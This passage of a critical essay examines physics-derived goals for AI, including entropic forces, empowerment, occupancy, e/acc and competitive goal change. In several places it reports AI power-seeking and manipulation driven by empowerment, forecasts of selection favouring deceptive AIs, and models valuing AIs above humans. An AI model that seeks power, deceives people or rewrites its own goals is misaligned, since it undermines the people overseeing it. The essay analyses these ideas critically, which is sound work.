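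These behaviours appeared only if the force was strong enough and τ was long enough. For the pole, τ had to be longer than the time it would take to swing through half a circle.

### Objections to the force

Wissner-Gross and Freer wrote this force into their simulations and chose which objects it acted on. Nobody has found it in nature. A real pole hangs down from its cart until someone adds a motor and a controller to swing it upright.

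In *Stuck in the middle again*, the science writer Ball (2013) reports Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis's objection that the physics was "made up". He answers that physicists often ask what would happen under a law that may not be real, because it helps them develop intuitions. He was less impressed by a promotional video for Wissner-Gross's start-up, which compared the discs to real animals and claimed that the company's software could make money trading stocks without being told to. Ball's defence is reasonable for the simulations, but a hypothetical law can't show what nature optimises.

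Wissner-Gross and Freer based this law on the maximum entropy production principle, which they extended from the present to the future. Salge and colleagues think that a proof of the original principle might give the force a physical basis, but they note that Dewar's attempts to prove it failed. Extending the principle to the future is also a large step, since rain trapped in a mountain hollow doesn't climb over the rim to reach a longer way down.

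Kappen (2013), in *Comment*, objects on more technical grounds that the force should be zero in these simulations. The entropy of a path is the sum of the uncertainty at each step. Wissner-Gross and Freer used random noise of the same strength everywhere, so each step adds the same uncertainty wherever the system starts.

You can see the problem with a particle on a row of five squares. At each tick, a coin toss sends it left or right. Over two ticks, a particle that starts in the middle has four equally likely paths, which is 2 bits of entropy. What happens at the end of the row depends on the wall:

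- If a particle that would hop into the wall stays where it is, it still has two possible moves at each tick. It has four paths and 2 bits of entropy, so there is no force.
- If the wall makes it turn back, it has only one possible move from the end square. It then has two paths and 1 bit of entropy, so the force pushes it towards the middle.

According to Kappen, the collisions in the simulations were elastic, and elastic collisions don't change the entropy. If the walls did remove paths, he says, the behaviour would come entirely from the walls. He accepts that the result might be different if some variables were hidden, which could explain the tool use and the cooperation but not the particle in the box or the pole. In continuous time, the path entropy becomes infinite. You can instead compare it with the entropy of a reference motion, but Wissner-Gross and Freer don't specify one.

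*The entropic basis of collective behaviour* (2014) uses the same principle to model how animals move in groups, but interprets it as a statement about our knowledge. If we are as uncertain as possible about which future path an animal will take, we should expect it to make choices that lead to many paths. On this reading the principle is a rule of inference, like maximum entropy production in Dewar's later view, so it doesn't show that the animal itself maximises anything.

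### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed a different measure of options in *Empowerment* (2005). They noticed that sugar gives a bacterium more places to go, status gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates, and money gives a person more opportunities. They suggested that these are examples of "a local and universal utility function" that helps animals survive.

Empowerment is the largest amount of information that an agent's actions can carry into its later observations:

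E = max I(A; S)

A is a sequence of actions, and S is what the agent's sensors register afterwards. I(A; S) is their mutual information, the number of bits you can learn about A from S. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions, so E depends on what the agent could do rather than what it does. Communications engineers call the same quantity channel capacity.

Suppose an agent on a large grid can stay where it is or move one square north, south, east or west. If it moves reliably and can tell which square it is on, its empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of squares it can reach.

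| Starting place | Squares within one move | Empowerment (bits) | Squares within two moves | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open grid | 5 | 2.32 | 13 | 3.70 |
| Beside a wall | 4 | 2.00 | 9 | 3.17 |
| Corner | 3 | 1.58 | 6 | 2.58 |

If the floor is so slippery that the agent slides to a random square whatever it does, its empowerment is zero. It is also zero if the agent cannot perceive where it is. Klyubin and colleagues point out that a neurosurgeon might see that you can make a particular neuron fire, but you would never know you had this control unless you perceived some effect of it.

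*Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (2023) compares empowerment with causal entropic forces and explains that empowerment leaves out variation the agent can't control. For example, a raft in rapids has many possible paths, but a passenger without a paddle has very little empowerment because they have little control over which path it takes.

Salge and colleagues hypothesise that organisms without a specific goal behave as if they were maximising empowerment, though they say the research so far isn't conclusive. They also treat zero empowerment as equivalent to death, which would give an agent that maximises empowerment a reason to stay alive. However, a dormant seed can do almost nothing all winter, and it survives because it stays inactive.

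Klyubin and colleagues use an example to show how empowerment can differ from fitness. If an animal lives in total darkness, evolving for empowerment would remove its eyes. But if it can produce a flash that it sees, evolving for empowerment would preserve both the eyes and the flash, whether or not the flash is useful. Natural selection would probably remove a flash that only attracted predators.

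### The maximum occupancy principle

*Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022) proposes the maximum occupancy principle, which says that agents try to use their options rather than just have them, by passing through as wide a variety of future actions and states as they can. At each step, the agent scores how unpredictable its action and the resulting state are, with later steps counting for less. The agent has a reason to avoid starving, because once dead it can no longer vary its actions or states.

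A causal entropic force depends on the paths that random jostling would produce, while the occupancy principle concerns the paths that an agent produces by choosing. Empowerment also involves choice, but an agent can have high empowerment while doing the same thing every day, because empowerment measures the options available to the agent and not whether it uses them.

The 2022 paper compared the occupancy principle with empowerment in a grid of four connected rooms. Its empowerment agent moved to the square with the highest empowerment among those it could reach next, and broke ties at random. Nothing in this rule makes an agent leave once it has found the best square nearby, whereas an occupancy agent has a reason to keep visiting the other rooms.

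Both principles leave out what the options are for. Someone who has found a job she loves and goes to the same café every morning scores badly on occupancy, but it doesn't follow that she should change jobs.

### Calculating empowerment

Salge and colleagues describe empowerment as independent of any task, apart from minor parameters. But changing one of these parameters, the number of moves the agent looks ahead, can reverse its preference. For example, an agent might choose between the middle of a closed room of nine squares and the middle of a long corridor one square wide. With one move, it can reach five squares in the room and three in the corridor, so it prefers the room. With ten moves, it can reach only nine squares in the room, or 3.17 bits, but 21 in the corridor, or 4.39 bits, so it prefers the corridor.

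Looking further ahead also takes a lot of computation, since five actions give nearly ten million sequences of ten moves. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) describes the standard algorithm as too slow for a robot to use while operating. With continuous movements, there is usually no exact formula for the channel capacity. *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization* (2020) states that it is known only in a few special cases, such as a linear channel with Gaussian (bell-curve) noise.

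*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) uses this special case as an approximation. It treats the effects of actions as linear, adds noise to the sensors and works out how the agent should divide limited effort between the directions it can influence. The designer also chooses a "sensor" that selects which parts of the future count. A robot gains from being able to move a cup only if its sensor covers the cup as well as the position of its own arm. As with active inference, the designer has to decide what the robot values.

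### An AI that keeps its own options open

Live Science's *Physicist Proposes New Way To Think About Intelligence* presented Wissner-Gross and Freer's theory as the reverse of the familiar science-fiction story in which a computer becomes intelligent and then tries to take over the world. In the theory, the impulse to control the future comes first and produces the intelligence. If this were true of all intelligence, no one could build an AI without the impulse. But a chess program plays extremely well without trying to control anything except the game.

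*Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (Hayashi and Takahashi, 2025) makes a more precise claim about an ideal agent called AIXI. AIXI considers every environment that a computer could simulate and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. No real computer could run it, so Hayashi and Takahashi study Self-AIXI, a version that learns partly by predicting its own actions. They add a penalty for the gap between the agent's predictions, ζ, and the optimal policy, π*. If the penalty's weight is zero, the agent is the original Self-AIXI.

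Variational empowerment is an estimate of empowerment that can't exceed the true value. Hayashi and Takahashi derive the following formula for it:

variational empowerment = I − D(π* ‖ ζ)

I is the mutual information between the agent's actions and what follows them, and D is the divergence between the two policies, summed over the steps. As the agent learns, D falls to zero. Hayashi and Takahashi conclude that a universal agent maximises its empowerment.

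This conclusion doesn't follow, because a smaller D brings the estimate closer to I without making I any larger. Similarly, repairing a fuel gauge that reads too low raises the reading but doesn't add fuel to the car.

The formula also makes a questionable substitution. Measuring empowerment requires knowing how well an observer could work out the agent's actions from their results, but Hayashi and Takahashi use the probability that the agent would choose each action. Suppose an agent on the grid chooses each of its five moves with equal probability. In the open, an observer can tell from its new position which move it chose, so the probability the observer gives the correct move rises from 1/5 to 1. In a cell of one square, the agent's position never changes, so that probability stays at 1/5. The agent's own probability of choosing the move is 1/5 in both places, so it doesn't show whether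 the agent is free to move.

The conclusion itself is false. If AIXI gets the highest reward for sitting in a cupboard forever, it will do so, even though it has hardly any options there.

Hayashi and Takahashi argue more convincingly that an agent with a drive for empowerment would seek power even if it gained no reward from it. Most accounts of power-seeking treat power as an instrumental goal. An agent that values empowerment for its own sake would have a second motive to seek power, which could lead it to manipulate people. But the argument applies only to agents with such a drive, and the paper has no experiments that show how strong the effect would be.

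### An AI that keeps people's options open

An AI could instead try to increase the options of the people it works for. This is attractive because a helper can often be useful without knowing exactly what you want. *Open-ended ethics of phenomena*, a post on a discussion forum, quotes a proposal for an altruistic agent that maximises the number of states another agent can reach. The post's examples include opening a door for someone. In 2020, Yuqing Du and colleagues proposed an assistant that increases a person's empowerment without first inferring her goal.

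Jacob Cannell proposed empowering others as a general approach to AI alignment. The main argument for this is in a comment, apparently by Cannell, on *Reaction to “Empowerment is (almost) All We Need”*, a response to his proposal. The comment assumes that a person's utility is a sum over time in which later years count for less. If the discount factor is 0.9 per year, a holiday in 20 years counts for 12% as much as the same holiday now. As the factor approaches 1, distant years matter more, and the person's utility supposedly approaches her empowerment. With a factor of exactly 1, according to the comment, every agent would have the same instrumental plan of taking control of the universe.

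The comment acknowledges that people discount the future and care about one another. It suggests learning short-term wishes separately, since they are easier to learn, and using empowerment only for the long-term part.

This division is sensible, but people with different goals can share a plan. An assistant that only increased options could help both a gardener and a cathedral builder buy land, but it couldn't advise either of them on what to put there.

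### The board of useless switches

Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, show how badly an empowerment-maximising assistant can go wrong. In their example, a person has one of four possible goals and three steps in which to act. The assistant can do one of two things:

- It can give her a board with seven switches but block all four goals. At each step, she can flip one switch or do nothing. This gives her 8 × 8 × 8 possible histories, or 9 bits of empowerment.
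- It can freeze the switches and let her reach any of the goals. She can reach one of four goals at one of three steps, or none at all. This gives her 13 possible histories, or 3.70 bits.

An assistant that maximises her empowerment will give her the board, even though it is worthless to her. Adding switches or steps makes this preference stronger. The animal that keeps its eyes because it can flash in the dark is similar.

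An alternative is individual power, a measure from Jobst Heitzig and a colleague, Potham, which starts from a list of goals the person might have:

power = log₂(C₁^ζ + C₂^ζ + …)

Each C is the probability that the person would achieve one of these goals if she tried, possibly reduced for delay. Heitzig and Potham require the exponent ζ to be greater than 1 so that reliable success counts for more. If ζ were 1, one certain goal would score the same as two goals with a 50% chance each. If ζ is 2, the certain goal contributes 1 and the two uncertain goals contribute 0.5 in total.

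The person has no power with the switches, because every C is zero, but with real help every C is 1 and her power is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. This measure gives the right answer because it includes a list of goals, whereas empowerment was designed to work without one.

You can't avoid the list just by watching whether people's goals affect what happens, because a goal can affect the outcome without being achieved. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use the term goal revelation for the amount of information that the outcome gives an observer about the person's goal. If a lift's two buttons were wired the wrong way round, you could always work out which floor a passenger wanted from where she ended up, but she would never get there. In their version, a working interface achieves either goal 90% of the time and reveals 0.9 bits. If you swap its outcomes, it still reveals 0.9 bits but never achieves the goal.

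They also compared the measures in 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. Every outcome was a possible goal and no controls were swapped, so neither of these problems could arise. Even so, the same state had the most empowerment and the most goal revelation in only 57.8% of the environments. The disagreements were mostly small, since the state with the most revelation was on average at the 98th percentile for empowerment. These were one-step simulations without human participants, so they don't show how a real assistant would behave.

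Ruiz-Serra and colleagues don't claim that any of these measures is a safe goal for an AI. They note that an AI maximising individual power could manipulate the choice of goals, for instance by filling the list with things everyone can already do, such as sitting down and standing up. They think some of their statistics could help monitor whether people are losing control, and they recommend using these as a measurement, not as a training signal.

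### Using options up

People often want to give up options. A couple who have a child lose many of the evenings, holidays and careers they could have had. A promise is valuable because the person who makes it gives up the option of doing otherwise. An assistant that maximised people's options would treat these choices as losses, and might try to prevent them.

A longer horizon helps in some cases, such as medical school, which closes off other activities for years but makes new ones possible later. A longer horizon doesn't help with an elderly woman who wants to give her savings to her grandchildren, because the gift would leave her with fewer options for the rest of her life. Individual power works better in her case if the list of goals includes making the gift. But once she has made it, the assistant would still have a reason to stop her from giving away the next thing.

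*Reaction* raises a related fear, that an AI would gradually remove the difference between you and a version of you who cares only about the very long term. If you wanted to live alone in the mountains, the AI might stop you because you would have more influence in a city. *Reaction* suggests that the AI should tolerate choices that look suboptimal, partly because it can't be sure that they are. This would protect you only while the AI remained uncertain. A right to make such choices would be more reliable, but it would limit the maximisation of options rather than follow from it.

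An AI that keeps people's options open also needs a rule for weighing one person's options against another's, and measuring options more accurately won't determine which rule is right. Suppose it can either increase the number of goals Ann can achieve from 2 to 4 or increase Ben's from 200 to 400. Each change adds one bit, so a sum of bits rates them equally. A simple count of goals favours Ben, who would gain 200 goals while Ann would gain 2. A third rule might give priority to Ann because she has fewer options.

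People's options also conflict. If Ann and Ben both want to buy the same house, helping one may leave the other without it. The comment on Cannell's proposal suggests empowering anything that acts like an agent, weighted by the evidence that it is one. But an assistant following this rule would also empower a burglar, who is clearly an agent, and most people wouldn't want that.

### Options for everything

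*Reaction* goes further and proposes that an AI maximise the diversity of states in the universe, including past and future ones. It presents this as the least harmful target if people are going to build a maximiser anyway. Diversity here means differences in kind, so 0123456789 is more diverse than 1010101010, which only alternates between two digits. The AI would also have to preserve ecosystems, because they produce new kinds of things that couldn't appear without them.

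*Open-ended ethics of phenomena* also includes non-living things. It proposes that an AI should increase the range of actions open to as many phenomena as possible, while selecting out behaviours that don't benefit others. To prevent frantic change, it prioritises existing phenomena over potential ones and natural rates of change over abnormal ones. It also proposes taking more care where there is more conscious experience.

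Before an AI could maximise diversity, an engineer would need a way to measure how different two things are. *Reaction* says that a cat is closer to a dog than to a chair, but a comparison of their chemical elements and a comparison of their suitability as pets could both give that ranking. The choice of measure matters for other cases. If it depended mainly on shape, thousands of beetle species might count as near-duplicates, and the AI could let most of them die out.

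Diversity can also conflict with well-being. A world with every kind of pain and every kind of pleasure is more diverse than a world with only the pleasures. The post on phenomenal ethics acknowledges that people much prefer well-being to torture, and argues that its principle would produce well-being because suffering restricts what a creature can do. Suffering often does, but a person with chronic pain may still be able to work, travel and see her friends. She would want the pain to stop even if that gave her no new options.

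## Reasons for giving an AI nature's target

None of the quantities considered so far is the target of every self-organising system. Even if flames, forests and people all maximised entropy production, for example, someone would still have to explain why an AI should do the same. They could argue that entropy production is nature's purpose, that an AI with any other goal would lose to its rivals, or that the goal is simple and favours no one.

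### From "is" to "ought"

In 1740, the philosopher David Hume complained that writers on morality begin with statements about what is the case and then switch, without explanation, to statements about what ought to be. The argument "All self-organising systems maximise entropy production, so an AI ought to maximise it" has the same gap. Its conclusion follows only with an added premise, such as "an AI ought to maximise whatever self-organising systems maximise". No measurement of a flame or a forest could support that premise, and people routinely reject similar ones. For example, dirty wounds naturally tend to become infected, but people don't take that as a reason to leave them unwashed.

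You could try to close the gap by defining "good" as "increases entropy production". G. E. Moore objected to definitions of this kind in 1903, partly in response to Herbert Spencer's attempt to base ethics on evolution. Someone who knows exactly how much entropy a forest fire produces can still wonder whether the fire is good, whereas nobody who understands the words wonders whether a bachelor is unmarried. So "good" and "increases entropy production" don't mean the same thing.

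Moore's argument leaves open the possibility that goodness is entropy production even though the words have different meanings, just as water is H₂O even though people could once wonder whether it was. But chemists had evidence about water, since they could split it into hydrogen and oxygen and then burn the hydrogen to get water back. It is hard to say what would count as similar evidence about goodness, unless entropy production closely matched what people judge to be good after careful thought. Forest fires and badly insulated houses suggest that the match is poor, since both produce a lot of entropy and few people would call them good.

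The biologist Thomas Henry Huxley, Darwin's best-known defender, gave another answer in a lecture in 1893. He argued that evolution produced both human sympathy and human cruelty, so a thief follows nature as much as a philanthropist does. Knowing how both tendencies evolved doesn't settle which one to act on. Huxley thought that moral progress depended on resisting the struggle for existence, and he later compared civilisation to a garden, which lasts only while a gardener keeps out the plants that would otherwise take over. He accepted that the gardener is part of nature too, but that makes pulling up weeds as natural as letting them grow, so the principle of following nature can't help the gardener choose between them.

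### The "will of the universe"

The best-known recent appeal to nature's purpose comes from effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that wants technology, especially AI, to advance faster. According to *Tech Strikes Back* in The New Atlantis, a Twitter user called Beff Jezos announced the movement in May 2022. The podcast Bankless identifies him as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who founded the AI company Extropic.

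Two months later, Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) set out the movement's basis in physics in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They start from England's dissipative adaptation, which they take to show that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy and converts it to more entropy. They treat evolution as a special case of this principle and intelligence as a faster version of it. They also consider capitalism a form of intelligence, because it directs resources towards the companies and other groups that are useful to civilisation. The movement aims to follow the "will of the universe" by helping this process along. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* likewise describes the core of e/acc as the idea that a simple physical principle favours ever more complex, intelligent and productive life.

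A reader replied to the notes by imagining a doctor who declines to treat your mother's cancer. The doctor explains that the will of the universe is for the cancer to consume her so that the nitrogen, carbon and phosphorus in her body can feed younger living things. An accelerationist could answer that societies with hospitals use more energy than societies without them, but this wouldn't be a reason to treat a patient who planned to spend her remaining years in a small cabin, using little energy.

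The notes also contain a better argument. Beff Jezos and bayeslord value life and intelligence and want them to last. Most free energy lies beyond the solar system, so a civilisation that never leaves it limits its own future. They also expect that a civilisation that tries to stay the same will eventually fall behind one that adapts. This argument doesn't need the universe to have a will, and it avoids Hume's objection because it starts from the belief that intelligence is worth preserving.

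However, the physics then only helps to find the means, and the goal comes from the people making the argument. A change of wording makes this easy to miss. The notes first describe life as converting free energy to entropy, but when they discuss the will of the universe, they describe civilisation as converting free energy "to utility". These are different processes, since a forest fire is very good at converting free energy to entropy but doesn't convert it to utility.

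The two goals would conflict if unconscious machines turned out to use energy faster than conscious minds. Someone whose goal was entropy production would welcome the machines, but someone who wanted the "light of consciousness" to spread to the stars, as Beff Jezos and bayeslord put it in their notes, would be horrified. Jezos and bayeslord say there is no need to worry about intelligent "zombies", which would have no consciousness, because conscious minds will have a thermodynamic and evolutionary advantage over them, but they don't explain why.

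The physics also supports the argument less than the notes suggest. England's inequality gives only a minimum for the heat a replicator releases, and the simulated magnet came to absorb less work from familiar fields. Beff Jezos and bayeslord also use Fisher's theorem to argue that regulation slows progress by reducing variety, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that mean fitness rises, as the prisoner's dilemma showed. Markets may well benefit from variety, but showing this would require evidence from markets.

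### A law that nobody can break

Some writers draw a gloomier conclusion from the same physics. Merlo and Barandiaran (2024), in *Beyond fatalism*, call this view accelerationist fatalism. One of their examples is Haff, who doubts that treaties and regulations will do much in the long run to limit fossil fuel use, because he thinks humans can't ultimately control the growth in energy use.

If Haff is right, the law is useless as advice, because a government that bans AI obeys it as fully as one that subsidises AI. As with Tyler's goal, recommending the tendency makes sense only if people can resist it. But if they can, the accelerationist needs a reason to side with it, and Hume's gap between "is" and "ought" means that the tendency's existence alone doesn't provide one.

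Rod Swenson, who proposed the law that Han and colleagues tested with silver flakes, illustrates it with a house in winter. Heat leaks slowly through the walls and under the doors, but when a window is open, heat pours out through it, as if the system had chosen the fastest path available. Merlo and Barandiaran object that the law doesn't explain why the window is open. A difference in temperature can't open it. The law also doesn't explain why people build houses to keep heat in. The outcome depends on which paths are "available", and the residents have a lot of control over that. Merlo and Barandiaran conclude that a theory of life has to include the ability of living things to set their own goals.

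Even a philosopher who believes in natural purposes could deny that an AI has one. Aristotle thought that natural things have purposes of their own, so an oak grows and reproduces because of what it is, while a bed is for sleeping on only because people made it for that. Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, argues that an AI is like the bed, since its ends come from the people who design, train and deploy it. Its materials keep their own properties, just as the wood in a bed can still burn. But the chips give off heat whether the AI is translating poetry or playing chess, so the heat doesn't determine which of these it should do.

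### Superman's weakness

The argument from competition avoids Hume's objection if the AI, or the people who build it, already want it to survive. Tyler illustrates it with a scene from *Superman II* in which an evil alien discovers that Superman cares about humans and uses this to attack him. An AI that had to obey humans, or look after them, might have the same weakness if it met a hostile civilisation. Humans are also bad at space travel, so an AI that wanted to keep them around might stay on Earth, where a large meteorite could hit it. Tyler reports that Hollerith called departures from the most fundamental goal "moral contaminants". If two superintelligent agents with incompatible goals met, Tyler thinks one would probably displace the other eventually, though he accepts that we are unlikely to meet another civilisation soon.

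The usual reply is instrumental convergence, an idea that the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro developed in 2008 and Bostrom extended. An agent with almost any long-term goal has reasons to protect itself, keep its goal, become more intelligent, improve its technology and gather resources. Bostrom argues that even an AI that cares only about what happens on its home planet would have reason to collect resources from the rest of the universe. It could use them to build stronger defences for the planet and computers to work out how best to use the planet. Once the AI can build a self-copying space probe, expansion takes little more than launching the first one. An AI that cared about humans could therefore spread as widely as any other, and it would have an excellent reason to deflect the meteorite.

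An AI that maximised entropy production would have to save fuel now in order to burn more later, because burning it as fast as possible would leave none for defence. An AI with human values can also save fuel for later. Its only extra handicap is whatever resources it needs to remember those values.

Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term future, estimated how much having other goals would slow a civilisation's expansion. He imagined two neighbouring civilisations that start to colonise space at about the same time. The Locusts want only to expand, and the Eudaimonians want to fill the universe with happy lives. Both send out self-copying probes, which have to carry enormous amounts of information for navigation and manufacturing. Instructions to create happy lives once the race is over might increase this information by a billionth. Most of a probe's mass is other equipment, so the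 extra data might slow it by only a trillionth. When the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind, and luck with meteorites would affect the race far more than the extra data.

This tiny difference would eventually decide the winner of an endless race, but it may not decide this one, because the universe is expanding and galaxies more than a few billion light years away are already out of reach.

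Shulman's fractions are guesses. The Eudaimonians' plan also requires them to devote almost nothing to happiness until there is nowhere left to settle. The economist Robin Hanson replied that this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience. He also expected error-correcting codes to stop the probes' goals from mutating as they copied themselves. Another commenter raised the harder problem that the Eudaimonians might have to devote everything they had to defending the places they had settled.

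The alien attacks Superman by using what he cares about against him, which doesn't depend on costs. But any agent would be open to this kind of attack unless it wanted nothing. An enemy could blackmail an AI that maximised entropy production, for example, by threatening to lock up a star's worth of fuel where it would never burn.

### When rivals can see your goals

An agent's goals can also affect how others treat it. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) use game theory to show why this might lead an AI to change its own goals. In one example, an AI promises to reward Alice if she is nice to it. Once she has been nice, rewarding her would gain it nothing. Alice foresees this, so she doesn't trust the promise and is mean. If she could see the AI change its goals so that it hated breaking its word, she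 would trust it and be nice, and the AI would be better off even by its old goals.

The same trick works in bargaining. If two agents have to agree on how to split $100 or get nothing, one that can't bear to receive less than $80 will probably get $80. But if both agents give themselves this goal, neither gets anything. It could also be useful for an AI to make itself hate giving in to blackmail.

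How much an AI would have to change depends on its surroundings. If it is by far the most powerful agent around, it can keep whatever goals it has. If it has a few powerful rivals, it will probably alter some of them. Miller and colleagues also describe a "hyper-competitive" environment, which meets four conditions:

- Many AIs compete for limited resources that they need to survive.
- An AI that falls slightly behind its neighbours dies.
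- All the AIs have the same technology.
- They don't agree to limit the competition.

Suppose an AI gets more resources the more weight it gives to influencing other agents, relative to its other goals. An AI that gives influence a weight of 60% will lose to one that gives it 70%, which will lose to one that gives it 80%. The survivors will have given up nearly all their original goals and will all want almost the same thing.

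This is a better argument than the one from Superman, but it doesn't support Tyler's goal. The survivors would be good allies and tough negotiators, and they would be hard to blackmail. An AI that began by maximising entropy production would have to abandon that goal, just as one that began by making paperclips would. Caring about humans could even be an advantage. Miller and colleagues suggest that an AI's treatment of life on Earth may show other civilisations what kind of partner it would be.

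It also doesn't follow that people should build an AI with the winning goals from the start, since an AI can wait until it meets a rival and then change its goals only as much as they recommend. Miller and colleagues show how even this can go wrong. An AI that wants paperclips and another that wants thumbtacks form an alliance, and both change their goals to value the two equally. A third, more powerful AI loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and threatens war unless they adopt its goals. By the allies' shared standard, the extra thumbtacks they could make in peace outweigh the loss of every paperclip, so they agree. The first AI, which originally wanted only paperclips, now hates them. It could have avoided this by ruling out, from the beginning, any later change that its original goal would reject. People who build an AI have the same reason to be careful about the first step.

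Competition may begin long before anyone meets aliens. In 2023, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued that natural selection will act on AIs as companies and armed forces copy the most useful ones and drop the rest. He expected this to favour AIs that deceive people and gain power. If he is right, an AI's goals may come to depend on what spreads rather than on what its designers intended. But the AIs that spread would be those that people chose to copy or couldn't stop, and they wouldn't necessarily be the ones that produce the most entropy. Hendrycks also meant his argument as a warning, and a forecast of harm is a reason to prevent it rather than add to it.

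### A goal that favours no one

Muehlhauser and Helm, in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, point out that it is difficult to specify what people want. This difficulty is the best reason to look for a goal in physics. People disagree about what is good, and nobody can write down even one person's values in full. Entropy production has a formula, which doesn't depend on the values of any country or religion.

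A blogger called Roko argued similarly for "universal instrumental values". He proposed that we should value for its own sake whatever the great majority of agents would seek as a means to their ends, and he thought this would be more objective than ordinary morality. His proposal closely resembles Hollerith's goal system zero, though Roko and Hollerith developed their ideas separately.

Yudkowsky answered that nearly everyone finds it useful to travel, but someone who valued driving for its own sake would drive around all day without a destination. He also noticed that Roko's examples, such as creativity, were all things that humans find appealing. A commenter suggested a less appealing example, destroying every agent with different goals. Yudkowsky granted that the number of agents who seek something is an objective question, because the answer doesn't depend on who asks. But the answer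 would only influence an agent that cared about it, and a machine that wanted only paperclips wouldn't care.

Another critic pointed out that agents who seek the same means don't necessarily agree on anything. If one agent wants as much suffering as possible and another wants as much pleasure as possible, both will seek power, but each will want the other to have none. Roko eventually agreed with most of the criticism. He concluded that liking universal values is itself a preference, which someone else can reject.

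One commenter hoped that a conscious AI would reach such a goal without help. They thought it would see through its arbitrary goals, much as Buddhists try to do in meditation, and settle on something like goal system zero. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis suggests otherwise. He defines intelligence as skill at predicting, planning and finding the means to an end, and an AI could be extremely skilled in this sense while wanting only to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay. It might understand that its goal was arbitrary, but it would have no motive to change the goal unless it also cared about whether its goals were arbitrary.

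*General purpose intelligence* compares the thesis to Hume's view that reason and morality are independent, but Bostrom's claim is narrower and could be true even if Hume was wrong. Even if some moral facts would motivate anyone who fully understood them, an AI could be brilliant at planning and unable to understand them. Miller and colleagues accept that nearly any goal can be combined with nearly any level of intelligence in some environment, and deny only that this holds in every environment.

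Simplicity doesn't single out entropy production, just as it didn't single out Hollerith's list. The goal favours no one, but only because it gives no weight to anyone's interests, like a judge who jails every defendant. People who ask for an impartial AI usually want it to give everyone's interests equal weight.

Yudkowsky's essay *Fake Utility Functions* (2007) suggests why simple goals look better than they are to the people who propose them. Someone announces that an AI needs only one principle. When a friend asks what would happen to love or music, the proposer finds a reason why the principle would protect them. But the proposer already valued love and music and worked backwards to the reason. An AI with only the principle would have no motive to look for such reasons. The accelerationists' unexplained confidence that conscious minds will beat unconscious ones may be an example of this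 backwards reasoning.

### What language models prefer

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, provide some evidence about the preferences AIs acquire when nobody writes down a utility function for them. In 2025, *Utility Engineering* reported that each current model's preferences were surprisingly consistent, even though researchers sampled them separately, and that larger models were more consistent. A utility function could therefore describe these models fairly well, but that doesn't show that they share a target with flames or forests.

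The preferences themselves don't look much like any of nature's supposed targets. Some models valued AIs above humans, which might suggest a goal of persistence or self-copying. But others had values opposed to those of particular individuals, and the researchers also found political biases. Neither has any obvious connection with entropy, fitness or keeping options open. They more likely come from the text the models learned from and the companies' later training.

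The researchers also adjusted a model's utilities to match those of a citizens' assembly, and its political biases decreased, including in situations that were not part of the adjustment. This is what you would expect of a retargetable system. It is weaker evidence about how models will act, since their stated preferences may not match their behaviour. Fourie also notes that there is still little empirical evidence about instrumental goals in AI.

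You could test a model for Tyler's goal directly by offering it choices between outcomes that differ in little except entropy production, such as leaving a heater running in an empty warehouse or switching it off. A model that had learned from what people write would almost certainly switch it off.

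## What an AI with such a target would do

If engineers gave an AI Tyler's goal anyway, they would have to choose between the rate of entropy production and the total. They would also have to specify which region of space counts, over what period, and whether later entropy counts for less. Tyler leaves these choices open, and they determine whether the AI burns its fuel today or keeps it for a trillion years.

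Given a tank of heating oil, an AI that maximised the present rate of entropy production would pour the oil on the ground and set light to it. An AI that maximised the total over a year would wait to burn it until the coldest night of the winter, because a joule of heat released into surroundings at absolute temperature T creates 1/T joules per kelvin of entropy. The oil creates about 8% more entropy if its heat goes into air at −10 °C instead of 10 °C.

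### Painting the Earth black

If the AI maximises the present rate and only the Earth counts, the best policy is fairly easy to work out. A planet that absorbs Q watts of sunlight and gives off the same amount of heat at temperature T produces entropy at a rate of

Q(1/T − 1/5,760)

where 5,760 K is the temperature of the Sun's surface. Lineweaver and Egan (2008), in *Life, gravity and the second law of thermodynamics*, supply the other figures. The Earth absorbs about 70% of the sunlight that reaches it, or 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts, and radiates as if it were at 255 K. It therefore produces about 4.5 × 10¹⁴ watts per kelvin.

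A completely black Earth would absorb about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts and warm up until it radiated at 279 K. Each joule would create less entropy at the higher temperature, but the extra sunlight would still raise the total to about 5.9 × 10¹⁴ watts per kelvin, roughly 30% more than now. The increase is about 2,700 times the rate at which people produced entropy by burning fossil fuels in 2008, so Tyler's oil wells and airliners hardly matter by comparison. If the greenhouse effect still added 33 degrees, the average surface temperature would rise from 15 °C to 39 °C.

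These figures are approximate. The formula leaves out a factor of 4/3 for the entropy of radiation, which would raise both figures by about a third. It also leaves out the entropy that clouds and ice create by scattering sunlight in all directions, which would narrow the gap a little.

A more serious simplification is that the formula gives each planet a single temperature. By this method, the darker Moon radiates at 274 K and produces about 24% more entropy per square metre than the Earth. But the Moon gives off most of its heat from hot ground in full sunlight, and if you calculate the temperature of each spot separately, it no longer produces more than the Earth. The best planet for this AI would therefore be black all over, with winds to spread the heat, and it wouldn't need any life.

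An AI that counted the whole solar system would have a different plan. The Earth intercepts less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so the AI would do better to take the planets apart and build something dark to absorb the rest.

### Waiting for a colder universe

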